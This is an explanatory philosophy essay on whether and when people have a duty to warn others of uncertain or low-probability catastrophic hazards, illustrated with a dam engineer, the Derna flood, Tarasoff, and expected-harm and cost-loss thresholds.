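# Duties to Warn of Uncertain and Low-Probability Catastrophic Hazards

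## What is a duty to warn, and what does uncertainty change?

A duty to warn is a moral duty to tell other people about a danger so that they can protect themselves. A driver who sees that a bridge is out has a duty to warn the drivers behind, and a doctor who learns that a patient may infect someone at home has a duty to warn that person. Hardly anyone disputes the duty in cases like these, where the danger is clearly real. It is much harder to say what someone owes to others when the danger may not exist. A scientist might have some evidence that a virus could kill millions and still think that it most likely won't. Whether she has to speak up, and how forcefully, depends on one's views about the duty to rescue and about risk.

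### The duty to prevent harm

The usual starting point is a thought experiment from the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which argues for giving money to famine relief. A man walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in even though he will muddy his clothes, because muddy clothes are insignificant beside the child's death. Singer drew from this the general principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also gave a weaker version, which he thought was enough for his argument, that applies only when we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant. In both versions distance makes no difference, so a stranger ten thousand miles away counts as much as a neighbour's child. The man at the pond also isn't excused if other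 people are standing around doing nothing.

T. M. Scanlon reached a similar principle from a different moral theory, on which an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* quotes his Rescue Principle, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve another person's dire plight, when one can do so "by making only a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice". Scanlon counts earlier rescues towards what a person has already given, so the principle doesn't demand endless sacrifice. Both philosophers therefore accept what we will call the duty to prevent harm, which is that a person who can prevent grave harm to others with little sacrifice ought to do it.

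Warning is one way of preventing harm, and it often takes very little effort. One phone call can save a whole street of people whom the caller could never have carried out of their houses, because once warned they can leave on their own. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, treat the duty to warn as a form of the duty to rescue that doctors already recognise. A psychiatrist must warn people whom a dangerous patient threatens, and clinicians must tell relatives or others about an infectious disease or a genetic risk when those people can act on the information. Rulli and Millum use these cases to show that a rescuer may have to sacrifice more than clean clothes. A doctor in the United States who breaks a patient's confidence may face a civil suit or even criminal charges, but can still have a duty to warn.

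*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* defends a narrower duty than Singer's. This duty arises from a direct encounter between rescuer and victim, so it normally requires them to be close to each other. The article says closeness matters partly because a nearby victim usually depends on one particular person's decision, and it allows that this can also happen at a distance. Its example is a drone operator who spots someone in peril through a remote camera and has the only drone in the area. Someone who alone knows about a danger is in much the same position towards everyone it threatens, even if she never meets them, so she probably has a duty to warn even on the narrower view. Her duty is less secure when several people know, because the article then gives the duty to the group, which has to share it out fairly, whereas for Singer each of them is as bound as if she were alone.

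Some philosophers think that ignoring the child would be terrible but deny that the child has a right to rescue. American law is mostly consistent with their view in practice. Heyman reports in *Foundations of the Duty to Rescue* that neither tort nor criminal law contains a general duty to rescue, although courts have kept adding exceptions. A person can therefore have a moral duty to rescue that no court would enforce.

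### From a visible danger to a possible one

The man at the pond can see that the child is in danger. Rulli and Millum similarly define rescue as averting "near-certain, serious harm", and Singer's principle of preventing something bad from happening is worded as if it will certainly happen otherwise. A warner often knows only that harm has some probability. She has to decide whether to warn before she knows if the danger is real, and if it isn't, her warning will have prevented nothing.

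Still, the harms in the medical examples are some way from near-certain. A patient who threatens someone may never act on it, and a genetic risk is a probability. So doctors accept some duties to warn of harms that may well not happen. Rulli and Millum don't say how unlikely a harm can be before the duty no longer applies, and the term "near-certain" doesn't help determine that.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, which may not be real or may never cause harm. A crack in a dam is a hazard even if it later proves harmless. A catastrophic hazard is one that could kill very many people at once, with human extinction as the extreme case. The definition includes "at once" because that is how people use the term. Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk* that Austrians called the death of 155 people in a train accident at Kaprun a catastrophe, while few would use the word for the 552 deaths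 on the country's roads in 2010.

Credence is how confident a person is that something is true, as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.01 that a dam will fail thinks it has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 100 chance of 500 deaths is 5 expected deaths. The 5 is an average over many such cases, since in any single case either 500 people die or none do. Risks with the same expected harm can differ in how many people could die. A one in a million chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as one certain death, although the first risk is more catastrophic on a definition that Stefánsson discusses.

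A warning is any message meant to let others protect themselves from a hazard. Some warnings are disclosures, which give an estimate and the reasons for it without urging action ("the inspection found seepage, and the engineer puts the chance of failure at 1 in 100"). Others are alarms, such as sirens, which urge people to protect themselves immediately.

### The engineer and the dam

Suppose an engineer inspects a dam above a town of 10,000 people and finds a damp patch low on its face. It may be the first sign that water is eroding the dam from within, or it may be nothing. Nobody else has noticed it. She can report it to the dam's owner and the town's officials, which will mean an awkward afternoon for her, or she can try to get the whole town to leave tonight. She has a stronger duty than a passing hiker would, if Rulli and Millum are right that professionals must accept greater burdens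 for rescues within their own field.

If she thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance that the dam will fail, the case is hardly different from the pond. She has to warn people in a way that gets them out.

If the chance is 1 in 100, she surely still has to make the report. It is less obvious that she should wake 10,000 people and have them evacuate, since 99 times out of 100 they would be leaving their homes because of a harmless damp patch.

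Most people's sense of a duty has probably faded a good deal by the time the figure is 1 in a million. If engineers sounded an alarm at every dam with a flaw like that, they would empty about a million towns for each dam that failed. Perhaps she should still note the patch in the inspection file, where it costs nothing and the next inspector will see it. And at 1 in a trillion even the note seems pointless. (It is also hard to see what she could find on a dam that would justify so exact a figure.)

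The duty seems to fade somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, but it is hard to identify a point where it stops, and the duty to disclose persists at lower probabilities than the duty to raise an alarm. Speaking up means the same awkward afternoon for the engineer whether the probability is 1 in 2 or 1 in a trillion, but the good she can expect to do shrinks as the probability falls. This suggests weighing that burden against the expected good to find a warning threshold, the lowest probability of a given harm at which a duty to warn of it arises.

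Such a threshold could hardly be the same for every harm. If all eight billion people in the world lived below the dam, a 1 in a million chance that they would all die would mean 8,000 expected deaths. That is the same expected harm as if the dam were certain to fail and kill 8,000 of the town's 10,000 people. So the low probability alone can't explain why a 1 in a million risk seemed negligible for the town.

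### Probability, size, and what a warning can change

How much good the engineer can expect to do depends on three quantities, which people easily run together when they talk about "the risk":

- the probability that the hazard is real, in the sense that the harm will come about if nobody acts;
- the size of the harm if it does;
- the share of that harm that a warning would avert.

The expected harm that a warning would avert is *p* × *H* × *s*, where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is its size and *s* is the share of it that the warning would avert. Expected harm alone is *p* × *H*, which can be enormous even when a warning would achieve nothing.

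For dams, there are figures for the last two. *A Procedure for Estimating Loss of Life Caused by Dam Failure* (Graham, 1999) set out a method for the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that manages dams, and the mining company OceanaGold has published a table of death rates based on it. In that table, a flood that destroys homes but leaves trees or wreckage for people to climb onto kills about 15% of the people in its path if they have less than 15 minutes' warning, 4% if they have between 15 minutes and an hour, and 3% if they have longer. If all 10,000 townspeople are in its path, about 1,500 would die with less than 15 minutes' warning and 300 with more than an hour. An early warning would therefore avert 1,200 deaths, or 80% of the harm. The sums for the engineer's four credences are as follows.

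| Credence that the dam will fail | Expected deaths without a warning | Expected deaths that an early warning averts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 600 |
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 12 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000000015 | 0.0000000012 |

The 80% applies only to that kind of flood and warning. In a gentler flood, which leaves buildings on their foundations, a warning lowers the death rate from 1% to 0.3%, so it prevents a similar share of deaths but saves far fewer people. Most of the gain comes from the first increase in warning time. In the example, moving from under 15 minutes to the next band saves 1,100 people, and going beyond an hour saves another 100. The Bureau of Reclamation has since revised Graham's method, but *Reclamation's Life Loss Estimating Methodology (RCEM)* (2019) still treats warning time and flood intensity as the most critical factors in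 the death rate.

All these figures are for people fleeing floodwater. A quiet report to the dam's owner might work better than any siren, because the owner could lower the reservoir and prevent the failure, bringing the averted share close to 100%. The share is zero if nobody believes the engineer, even if she is right, or if nobody can do anything about the hazard. There may be other reasons to tell people about a hazard they can't do anything about (they might want to say goodbye), but those reasons don't come from the duty to prevent harm. Similarly, Rulli and Millum's clinicians have to pass on a risk only when someone can act on it.

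The collapse of two dams above the Libyan city of Derna in September 2023 shows how far apart the three can come. According to Magdy (2023), in *Experts had long warned 'consequences will be disastrous'*, a report for the Associated Press, a storm had badly damaged the dams in 1986, a government study more than a decade later found cracks in them, and in 2022 the engineer Abdelwanees Ashoor wrote that "in the event of a big flood" the results for the city would be disastrous. That sentence is about the size of the harm. It leaves open how likely a big flood was. *Anatomy of a foreseeable disaster*, a later study of the flood, worked out that rain and flooding on this scale return every few decades, which means a chance of a few per cent in any one year. It also found that the failure of the dams made the damage nearly twenty times worse than if there had been no dams at all, and it put the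 casualties at more than 5,000. (Early counts of the dead ranged from about 4,000 to 11,300.)

Authorities in Derna failed to prevent much of the harm that a warning could have averted. Governments ignored a disclosure of the danger for years, and the municipality then warned of the wrong hazard. Before the storm, it urged people to leave the coastal areas for fear of a surge from the sea, but many residents said they got text messages telling them to stay at home.

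The engineer's case is simpler in one respect because she can assign a probability to her hazard. Stefánsson distinguishes cases where people know the probability of a catastrophe, cases where they can say only that it is more or less likely than something else, and cases where they know only that it is possible. An asteroid strike belongs to the first group because astronomers can calculate its probability confidently. His examples of risks that are usually called catastrophic but lack precise probabilities include artificial intelligence and geo-engineering. People now ask AI developers the engineer's question because some of these companies say that what they are building might cause a catastrophe. The companies also hold much of the evidence about that risk, so outsiders depend on them for a warning, much as the town depends on the engineer.

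## Does the duty depend on the facts, the evidence or the warner's belief?

The engineer's calculations started from her own credence that the dam would fail. That credence could be wrong about the dam, and it could also fit her evidence poorly, since a nervous inspector may overestimate the risk from a damp patch and a complacent one may underestimate the risk from a leak. An instruction to warn the town "when the dam is dangerous" could mean when it will in fact fail, when her evidence suggests that it will, or when she thinks that it will.

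Michael Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), separates three views about what a person ought to do. Applied to warnings, they are:

- the fact-based view, on which she ought to warn if warning is actually the best thing she can do;
- the evidence-based view, on which she ought to warn if that is the best option in the light of her evidence;
- the belief-based view, on which she ought to warn if she believes that it is the best option.

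Philosophers usually call these the objective, prospective and subjective views. Zimmerman intends all three to fit any moral theory, including theories about rights or virtues, so "best" needn't mean best in its consequences.

An engineer deciding at midnight whether to ring the mayor needs a single answer, so it doesn't help to say that each view is correct in its own sense of "ought". The philosopher W. D. Ross thought many disputes about right and wrong arise because people have different senses in mind. Zimmerman answers with the example of a doctor whose patient has a skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for him, the doctor believes B would be, and her evidence points to C. If she asks an adviser what she ought to do, and he tells her that objectively it is A, subjectively B and prospectively C, she still doesn't know which drug to give.

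### A sound dam and a failing one

Suppose the engineer is responsible for two dams. One is sound, but its pressure gauges have a fault that nobody could have detected, so all the evidence suggests that it is about to fail. The other is about to fail but has passed every test.

On the evidence-based view, she has a duty to warn the town below the sound dam but not the town below the failing one. The fact-based view implies the reverse. The belief-based view agrees with the evidence-based view if she believes her instruments, but not if she distrusts them.

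Most people would probably say that the duty depends on the evidence. An engineer who saw gauge readings that indicated danger and went home without warning anyone seems to have done something terrible, even though the dam held. If the dam failed after every test had indicated that it was safe, it seems harsh to say that she wronged the people below by not warning them.

The philosopher Peter Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, defends the fact-based view against this sort of intuition. In his example, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. Chen has every reason to think this is harmless, but someone has connected the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. On the fact-based view, as Graham presents it, Chen acts wrongly if she flips the switch but isn't to blame, just as someone isn't to blame for taking another person's coat because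 it looks exactly like their own. She would even deserve blame for not flipping the switch, because as far as she can tell she would be refusing to help for no reason.

Wrongness can be separated from blame in the dam cases too. On the fact-based view, the engineer who ignores the alarming gauges breaks no duty to warn, because the town was never in danger, but she deserves severe blame for being willing to let people drown. The engineer who stays silent about the failing dam breaks her duty but deserves no blame. The intuitions about the two dams may be about blame, so they don't refute the fact-based view.

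If the duty to warn depends on the facts, then probability plays no part in the duty itself, which is awkward for uncertain hazards. Suppose a hundred dams each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and one of them fails. On this view, the engineer had a duty to warn the people below that dam but not those below the other ninety-nine. No threshold of probability would trigger the duty, and estimates of the risk would only help the engineer guess where it lies.

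### The doctor and the three drugs

A case from Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) is harder to explain in terms of blame. A review of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, describes Zimmerman's version. Jill's patient has a skin condition that will become permanent if she does nothing. Jill knows that drug B will partly cure him. Of drugs A and C, A will cure him completely and C will kill him, but Jill has no evidence about which of the two is the cure.

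Jill should surely give him drug B, as a calculation with invented values illustrates. Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 70, no improvement 0 and death −10,000. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For drugs A and C, this is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000), or −4,950 each. For drug B it is 70, because a partial cure is certain.

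The fact-based view implies that Jill ought to give drug A, and so that giving B is wrong. This is a serious problem for the view because Jill can work out that giving B is wrong, since one of the other two drugs is certainly better. The review contrasts her with a doctor who can either prescribe penicillin or do nothing, and who can't tell whether penicillin will cure her patient or poison him. If it would cure him, the fact-based view implies that she ought to prescribe it. But she doesn't know that, so when she cautiously withholds it she isn't doing anything she believes to be wrong. Jill would have to think "I know this is wrong" while giving B, as any careful doctor would. Zimmerman assumes that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, so he concludes that the fact-based view is false.

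Warners are often in Jill's position. Suppose the engineer can evacuate the town tonight, say nothing, or tell the residents what she has found and suggest that they pack a bag. Evacuating is best if the dam is failing, and saying nothing is best if it is sound. She therefore knows that telling people to pack is not the best option, whatever the facts are. But if the probability of failure is 1 in 100, it might well be the right thing to do. Many disclosures are like drug B, which is a good reason not to make the duty to warn depend on the facts alone.

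Graham's answer, according to a blog post on his book, *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), is that a conscientious person in such a case picks the safe option, although it is slightly wrong, to avoid the risk of doing something much worse. He therefore has to give up the idea that conscientious people never knowingly do wrong. It is odd to call someone's act wrong when she couldn't sensibly have done anything else, but the position is consistent.

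The post questions whether much separates the two sides after this. A conscientious person ultimately cares about the facts, such as whether the patient lives or the town drowns, but she has to use her evidence to decide what to do. This seems right for warnings. Graham's engineer and Zimmerman's would look at the same gauges and tell the same residents to evacuate, though they would disagree about whether to call the warning a minor wrong.

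Advice seems to depend on whatever evidence the adviser has, not necessarily on all the facts. It is sometimes thought to support the view that the duty depends on the facts, because a colleague who has discovered a hidden cavity in the failing dam will tell the engineer "you ought to warn them", and won't add that, given her evidence, she ought to go home. But the post points out that people give advice in the same way when they know only a little more than the person they are advising. A colleague with one extra gauge reading will also say "you ought to warn them", although he may turn out to be wrong.

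### Which evidence counts?

The evidence-based view has its own difficulty, because it is hard to specify what counts as a person's evidence. Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* refers to the evidence "available" to the person. A reviewer of the book quotes him as conceding that he has "little to say by way of clarifying this crucial concept", and regards this as a serious gap.

The gap matters because of an objection in Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (2011), as described in the review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*. Harry has three options, each of which might cure his patient. If he does nothing, the patient could lose a foot. One drug could make the patient lose his left hand, which is worse, and another could make him lose his right hand, which is worse still. Harry's evidence determines the probabilities, but he hasn't worked them out and has to decide now. A reliable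 colleague then tells him that doing nothing doesn't have the highest expected value, but doesn't say which drug does.

Zimmerman agrees that a conscientious Harry would still do nothing. But Harry would then know that his choice isn't the one his total evidence supports, so he faces the same problem as Jill. Zimmerman therefore changed his view and now takes the relevant probabilities to be the credences that a person has actually formed and is justified in having.

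This deals with Harry's case, but it excuses too many people. The reviewer describes a jury that convicts an innocent defendant because unconscious racial bias has led it to misjudge the evidence. The defendant seems to have had a right to an acquittal, because his lawyers had undermined the case against him. On Zimmerman's later view, whether he had that right depends on which credences the jury would have left without its irrational ones. Similarly, an engineer who has a month of alarming seepage readings but has never worked out what they mean may have no justified credence that the dam is failing, and so perhaps no duty to warn anyone.

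A better revision may be to count the evidence that the warner has and could reasonably have worked through in the time available. Harry had no time, so the probabilities he hadn't calculated don't count against him. The engineer had a month to work through the evidence. This standard is vague about what is reasonable, but so are most standards of care.

### The warner who would rather not know

The belief-based view avoids these difficulties because, under it, evidence that a person hasn't taken in doesn't affect her duties. Spelman (2017) defends this view in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*. He argues that the main reason to reject the fact-based view, which is that taking unreasonable risks is wrong, is also a reason to prefer the belief-based view to the evidence-based one. He also thinks that people who break moral obligations deserve punishment. A doctor whose well-chosen,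 apparently safe drug unexpectedly kills her patient doesn't deserve punishment, so he concludes that she broke no obligation, although giving the drug wasn't the morally best thing to do.

The doctor's beliefs fit her evidence, so her case supports the evidence-based view equally well. The two views give different answers when a person's beliefs don't fit their evidence, and in those cases Spelman's view has consequences that are hard to accept. He admits that Hitler's order of genocide was morally permissible if Hitler believed that it was best, and that people with no beliefs about which option is best have no moral obligations. He doesn't regard either consequence as a good reason to reject the view.

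For a duty to warn, though, these consequences are an almost decisive objection, because they let a warner escape the duty without making the town any safer. If the duty depends on belief, an engineer who sees the damp patch and spends the evening persuading herself that it is condensation has no duty to warn once she is sincerely convinced. Nor does an engineer who avoids the damp side of the dam and so never forms a view about whether to warn.

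Spelman could reply that such an engineer usually suspects at some point that she ought to look more closely, and does wrong when she ignores that suspicion. But this doesn't cover someone who gradually stops worrying without ever thinking that she ought to check, which people do easily when an inquiry might be expensive or embarrassing.

On the evidence-based view, an engineer can't escape the duty to warn by persuading himself that the dam is safe, because the damp patch is still evidence whatever he believes. But he might escape it by avoiding evidence. An engineer who never inspects the dam has less evidence that it is failing than one who does, and so apparently has less of a duty to warn.

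She also has a duty to investigate, which arises from the evidence she already has, not from anything she would find. Suppose the damp patch supports a probability of 1 in 100 that the dam will fail. On the earlier figures, an early warning would avert 12 expected deaths. If an hour's inspection would settle whether the patch is harmless, she can keep almost all of that benefit and, 99 times out of 100, avoid waking the town. That far outweighs an hour of her time. The duty has limits, since at a probability of 1 in a trillion even an hour's inspection would not be worthwhile.

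The evidence-based view does describe inquiry strangely. One objection, in the review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, is that people investigate to discover what they already ought to do, whereas on Zimmerman's view investigating changes what they ought to do. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, also raises objections to letting a person's present evidence determine her obligations. It may be enough to reply that the engineer inspects the dam because she cares whether the town will flood. If she wanted only a clean record, staying ignorant would serve her well. The blog post on Graham argues similarly that people who aim only to avoid acting wrongly could succeed by making themselves incompetent, since very little is required of someone who can't do much.

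### Blame for not knowing

On the evidence-based view too, whether someone broke a duty is a separate question from whether they are to blame. The review of *Living with Uncertainty* explains that, for Zimmerman, obligation depends on evidence and blame depends on belief. An engineer who misreads her gauges may therefore have had a duty to warn without being to blame for her silence.

Zimmerman goes further and argues that people are rarely to blame for what they do in ignorance. On his view, someone who does wrong without realising it is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance. For that, she must have had control over her ignorance through something she did or failed to do earlier. If she didn't realise that this was wrong either, she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for that earlier ignorance, and so on. She is therefore to blame only if the chain ends in something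 she did while believing it to be wrong, and Zimmerman thinks that few chains do.

An engineer who skips an inspection because she is afraid of what she might find is culpably ignorant even on this strict test, if she knows she shouldn't skip it. So is an owner who tells his staff not to put bad news in writing, if he knows this is wrong. Someone who never thought of inspecting the dam isn't culpably ignorant on this test, though many people would still want to blame her, at least if inspecting dams was her job.

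The reviewer notes that Zimmerman treats the rarity of such chains as an empirical matter and doesn't try to establish it. An older reply comes from Thomas Aquinas, who held that ignorance doesn't excuse someone who would have done the same thing had she known. On this view, an owner who would have hidden an inspector's findings can't use the fact that he never saw them as an excuse.

### Does she have to know?

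A duty to warn can't require knowledge that the harm will happen, although people often suggest that the duty requires knowledge when they say after a disaster that someone "knew". If the dam has a 1 in 2 chance of failing, the engineer doesn't know that it will fail, but she plainly has to warn people. Similarly, Jill doesn't know that drug C is poison, but she mustn't prescribe it.

The duty requires a high enough credence. Jill arguably knows that drug C is as likely as not to kill, but this is knowledge of a probability, so the duty still arises at a probability well short of certainty, just as it would if knowledge were not required.

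The warner's credence also has to be reasonable. A man might dream that the dam will burst, wake up with a credence of 0.9 that it will, and sincerely believe that he ought to sound the siren. He would have a duty to sound it on the belief-based view, but on the evidence-based view the dream gives him no duty to warn anyone, although he might reasonably ask the engineer to inspect the dam.

### What a therapist should have determined

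Courts often handle ignorance by asking whether someone "knew or should have known" of a danger. The Supreme Court of California set out a famous version of this test in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Tatiana Tarasoff's parents alleged that Prosenjit Poddar had told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman, whom he didn't name but who was easy to identify as Tatiana. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational, and Moore's superior then stopped any further attempt to confine him. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October 1969.

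SMI Adviser, an information service for clinicians, says the court established a duty to warn in 1974 and then, after a rehearing, a broader duty to protect. Under the 1976 ruling, the duty arose when a therapist "determines, or pursuant to the standards of his profession should determine" that a patient seriously threatens someone. The therapist then had to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which might mean warning that person.

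"Determines" applies to what the therapist actually concluded, and "should determine" to what a competent colleague would have concluded. A therapist therefore couldn't escape the duty by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. The court cited a 1970 Florida case for a similar rule in medicine, under which a doctor who negligently fails to diagnose a contagious disease is liable to the people his patient infects, even though he didn't know there was anything to warn them about.

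The judges didn't adopt a fact-based rule either. They said a therapist wasn't negligent merely because hindsight proved their judgment wrong. A therapist who reasonably judged a dangerous patient harmless would be in the same position as the engineer whose failing dam had passed every test.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued that therapists can't reliably predict violence and that their predictions are wrong more often than right. If that was true, a therapist who predicted a killing certainly didn't know that it would happen. The court held that he could still have a duty to protect the victim, and that some unnecessary warnings were a reasonable price for the lives that others might save. In an earlier case it had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. It saw no conflict,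 because a warning doesn't take away anyone's liberty. The confidence that someone needs before acting can be much lower when the act does less damage, which is also why the engineer may have to disclose a danger when she shouldn't yet evacuate the town. (The numerical thresholds in other laws come later.)

Justice Mosk agreed with the result but wanted a belief-based rule, under which only a therapist who had actually predicted violence would have a duty to warn. He thought that predictions were too unreliable for the profession to have a standard, and that the majority's rule led into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". His worry is fair where experts can only guess, since there is then little that anyone should have determined. But his rule would have given therapists a reason to avoid forming predictions. Both rules led to the same result in this case, because the parents alleged that the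 therapists had predicted the killing.

The ruling is better evidence about how to treat ignorance than about who has a duty. Moore had told the police about Poddar, but they had no legal duty to warn Tatiana because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. A moral duty to prevent harm would very likely have applied to the police anyway.

### Whose credence sets the threshold?

The best arguments favour making the duty depend on evidential probability, the credence that the available evidence supports. "Available" should cover evidence that the warner has and had time to work through, and any she could have found by an inquiry that she had good reason to make. An engineer who never looked for a leak has broken her duty to investigate, but it is debatable whether she has also broken a duty to warn of a leak that she had no evidence of.

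The probability in a warning threshold is therefore the probability that the evidence supports, and the warner's own belief matters mainly for whether to blame her. If the readings support a chance of 1 in 100, the engineer has the duties that go with that chance, even if she feels sure it is closer to 1 in a million. She has no duty to evacuate the town if the readings support only 1 in a million, however frightened she is, though it would be understandable for her to check them again.

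## How probable must a harm be before there is a duty to warn?

The engineer's evidence gives some probability that the dam will fail, and she needs to know whether it is high enough to oblige her to warn anyone. The natural approach compares the harm a warning can be expected to avert with the burden it would impose. This gives an exact threshold, and judges and weather forecasters use versions of it. It is less clear that she has a duty to warn whenever the expected benefit exceeds the burden, or that a threshold based on everyone's combined risk is fair to each person.

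### The cost of warning and the cost of silence

As before, let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real and *s* the share of the harm that a warning averts. Let *L*, for loss, be the size of the harm (*H* in the earlier formula), to match the notation lawyers and meteorologists use. Let *c* be the burden of warning, whoever bears it, measured in the same unit as the harm, so that a lost night's sleep counts as some small fraction of a death. This is crude, but comparing the two requires a common unit.

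A warning averts an expected harm of *p* × *s* × *L*, while the cost *c* arises whether or not the dam was going to fail. Warning is therefore worth its cost when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *c*. Dividing both sides by *s* × *L* gives the threshold:

*p* > *c* / (*s* × *L*)

Suppose that the flood would kill all 10,000 townspeople, which is far worse than the flood in the earlier table, and that a warning would save half of them. Suppose also that an evacuation is as bad as 5 deaths, counting the road accidents and the misery of a night in a sports hall. The threshold for evacuating is 5 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 1 in 1,000. If a report to the regulator is only as bad as 0.05 deaths and would save as many people, its threshold is 1 in 100,000. Between those two figures she should report the damp patch, but evacuating the town would be worse than saying nothing. A disclosure has a lower threshold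 than an alarm simply because it costs less. (With the milder flood, where an early warning averts 1,200 deaths, the thresholds are 1 in 240 and 1 in 24,000.)

Both thresholds compare a warning with silence, but the engineer can also choose between the two warnings. If the report saved as many people as the evacuation, she would never have a reason to evacuate. Suppose instead that the report averts 40% of the deaths and the evacuation 50%. Evacuating then saves 1,000 more people if the dam fails but causes 4.95 more deaths either way, so it is the better choice only when the probability of failure is above about 1 in 200. This threshold is higher if the regulator is more effective, because reporting then averts more of the deaths.

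Some costs arise only if the alarm is false. People who spend a night in the sports hall because of a false alarm may pay less attention to the next siren. How much less is an empirical question, discussed later. If *f* is the extra cost of a false alarm, the four possible outcomes are as follows.

| | The dam would fail | The dam is sound |
|---|---|---|
| She raises the alarm | *c* + (1 − *s*) × *L* | *c* + *f* |
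| She stays silent | *L* | 0 |

The alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth its cost when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives:

*p* > (*c* + *f*) / (*s* × *L* + *f*)

If a false alarm is as bad as 5 further deaths, the threshold for evacuating rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500. The *f* in the denominator hardly matters here, since 5 is small compared with the 5,000 lives that the alarm could save. It would matter if a false alarm did damage on the scale of the flood itself, with *f* at 5,000, and the threshold would then be about 1 in 2.

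The threshold also depends on why a warning averts only part of the harm. In Roulston and Smith's model of weather warnings, in *The boy who cried wolf*, people who ignore a warning spend nothing on precautions. If half the town ignores the alarm, it saves half as many lives but also costs half as much, so the threshold is the same as if everyone had left. If everyone leaves and half of them drown on the road, the alarm still saves only half as many lives, but the town bears the full cost of evacuating, so the threshold doubles. The engineer therefore shouldn't wait for stronger evidence merely because some people won't believe her.

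### A leaking barge and icy roads

Judge Learned Hand stated the legal version of this rule in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, men from a tug carelessly adjusted the lines of a barge called the *Anna C* in New York harbour. The barge drifted off with five others and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but the bargee who looked after it had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody discovered the leak and warned the tugs. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

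Hand wrote that an owner's duty to guard against a barge breaking loose is "a function of three variables": the probability *P* that it will break away, the gravity *L* of the injury if it does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if *B* is less than *P* × *L*, or equivalently, if *P* is greater than *B* / *L*. This is the threshold formula for a precaution that averts all of the harm.

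Hand's algebra leaves out the share of the harm that a precaution averts, but the court considered it when dividing the damages. It thought the men from the tug would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the lines, so his absence didn't reduce what the barge's owner could recover for the collision. But if he had been aboard, his call for help would have prevented the sinking, so the owner had to bear a third of that loss.

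The Second Circuit used the formula more as a list of things to consider than as a calculation, and never put numbers into it. Hand noted that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", since a man has to go ashore at times. The court held only that it was fair to expect a bargee to be on board during the working hours of daylight, unless he had some excuse. The formula was applied to an owner's care of his own barge, so it doesn't settle whether a stranger on the pier would have had a duty to shout a warning.

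Meteorologists use a cost-loss model, dating from 1922, to calculate how probable bad weather must be before protection is worthwhile. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains it with a user who can either pay *C* for protection or risk a loss *L* from bad weather. If the chance of ice is *p*, a road authority that doesn't grit the roads loses *p* × *L* on average, so it should grit them when *p* is greater than *C* / *L*. Studies have put this ratio at 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.03 for drying raisins and between 0.01 and 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft. A raisin grower should therefore cover the crop when the chance of rain is above 3%. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies the same rule to a governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city, and counts human suffering as part of the loss.

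Because these ratios vary so much, no single threshold suits everyone. Richardson examined five-day rain forecasts and found that a plain forecast of rain or no rain was useless to anyone with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6. Forecasts that gave a probability helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose the probability at which to act. The people below the dam differ in the same way. A nursing home may need a whole day to move its residents, some of whom might die on the way, whereas a young couple with a car can leave in ten minutes. If the engineer discloses the probability instead of just sounding a siren when it reaches her own threshold, each of them can apply theirs.

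The engineer can't rely on the model as confidently as a forecaster can. The model assumes reliable probabilities, meaning that rain falls on about 10% of the days with a 10% forecast. Forecasters can check this against their records, but nobody can check whether 1 in 1,000 is right for one particular dam. The model also assumes that users care only about their average expense over many occasions. That is reasonable for a road authority, which decides whether to grit many times each winter, but a town destroyed by a flood has no later occasions on which to recover the loss. The engineer therefore needs some other reason to multiply harms by probabilities.

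### A small chance of disaster

Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, defends expected utility theory, on which a person should choose the option with the highest expected value. His argument doesn't depend on what happens in the long run. He thinks the only sound way to argue for the theory is to defend its axioms, the basic rules for consistent choice, one by one. He accepts that there are genuine reasons to doubt the theory but considers it nearer to the truth than its rivals.

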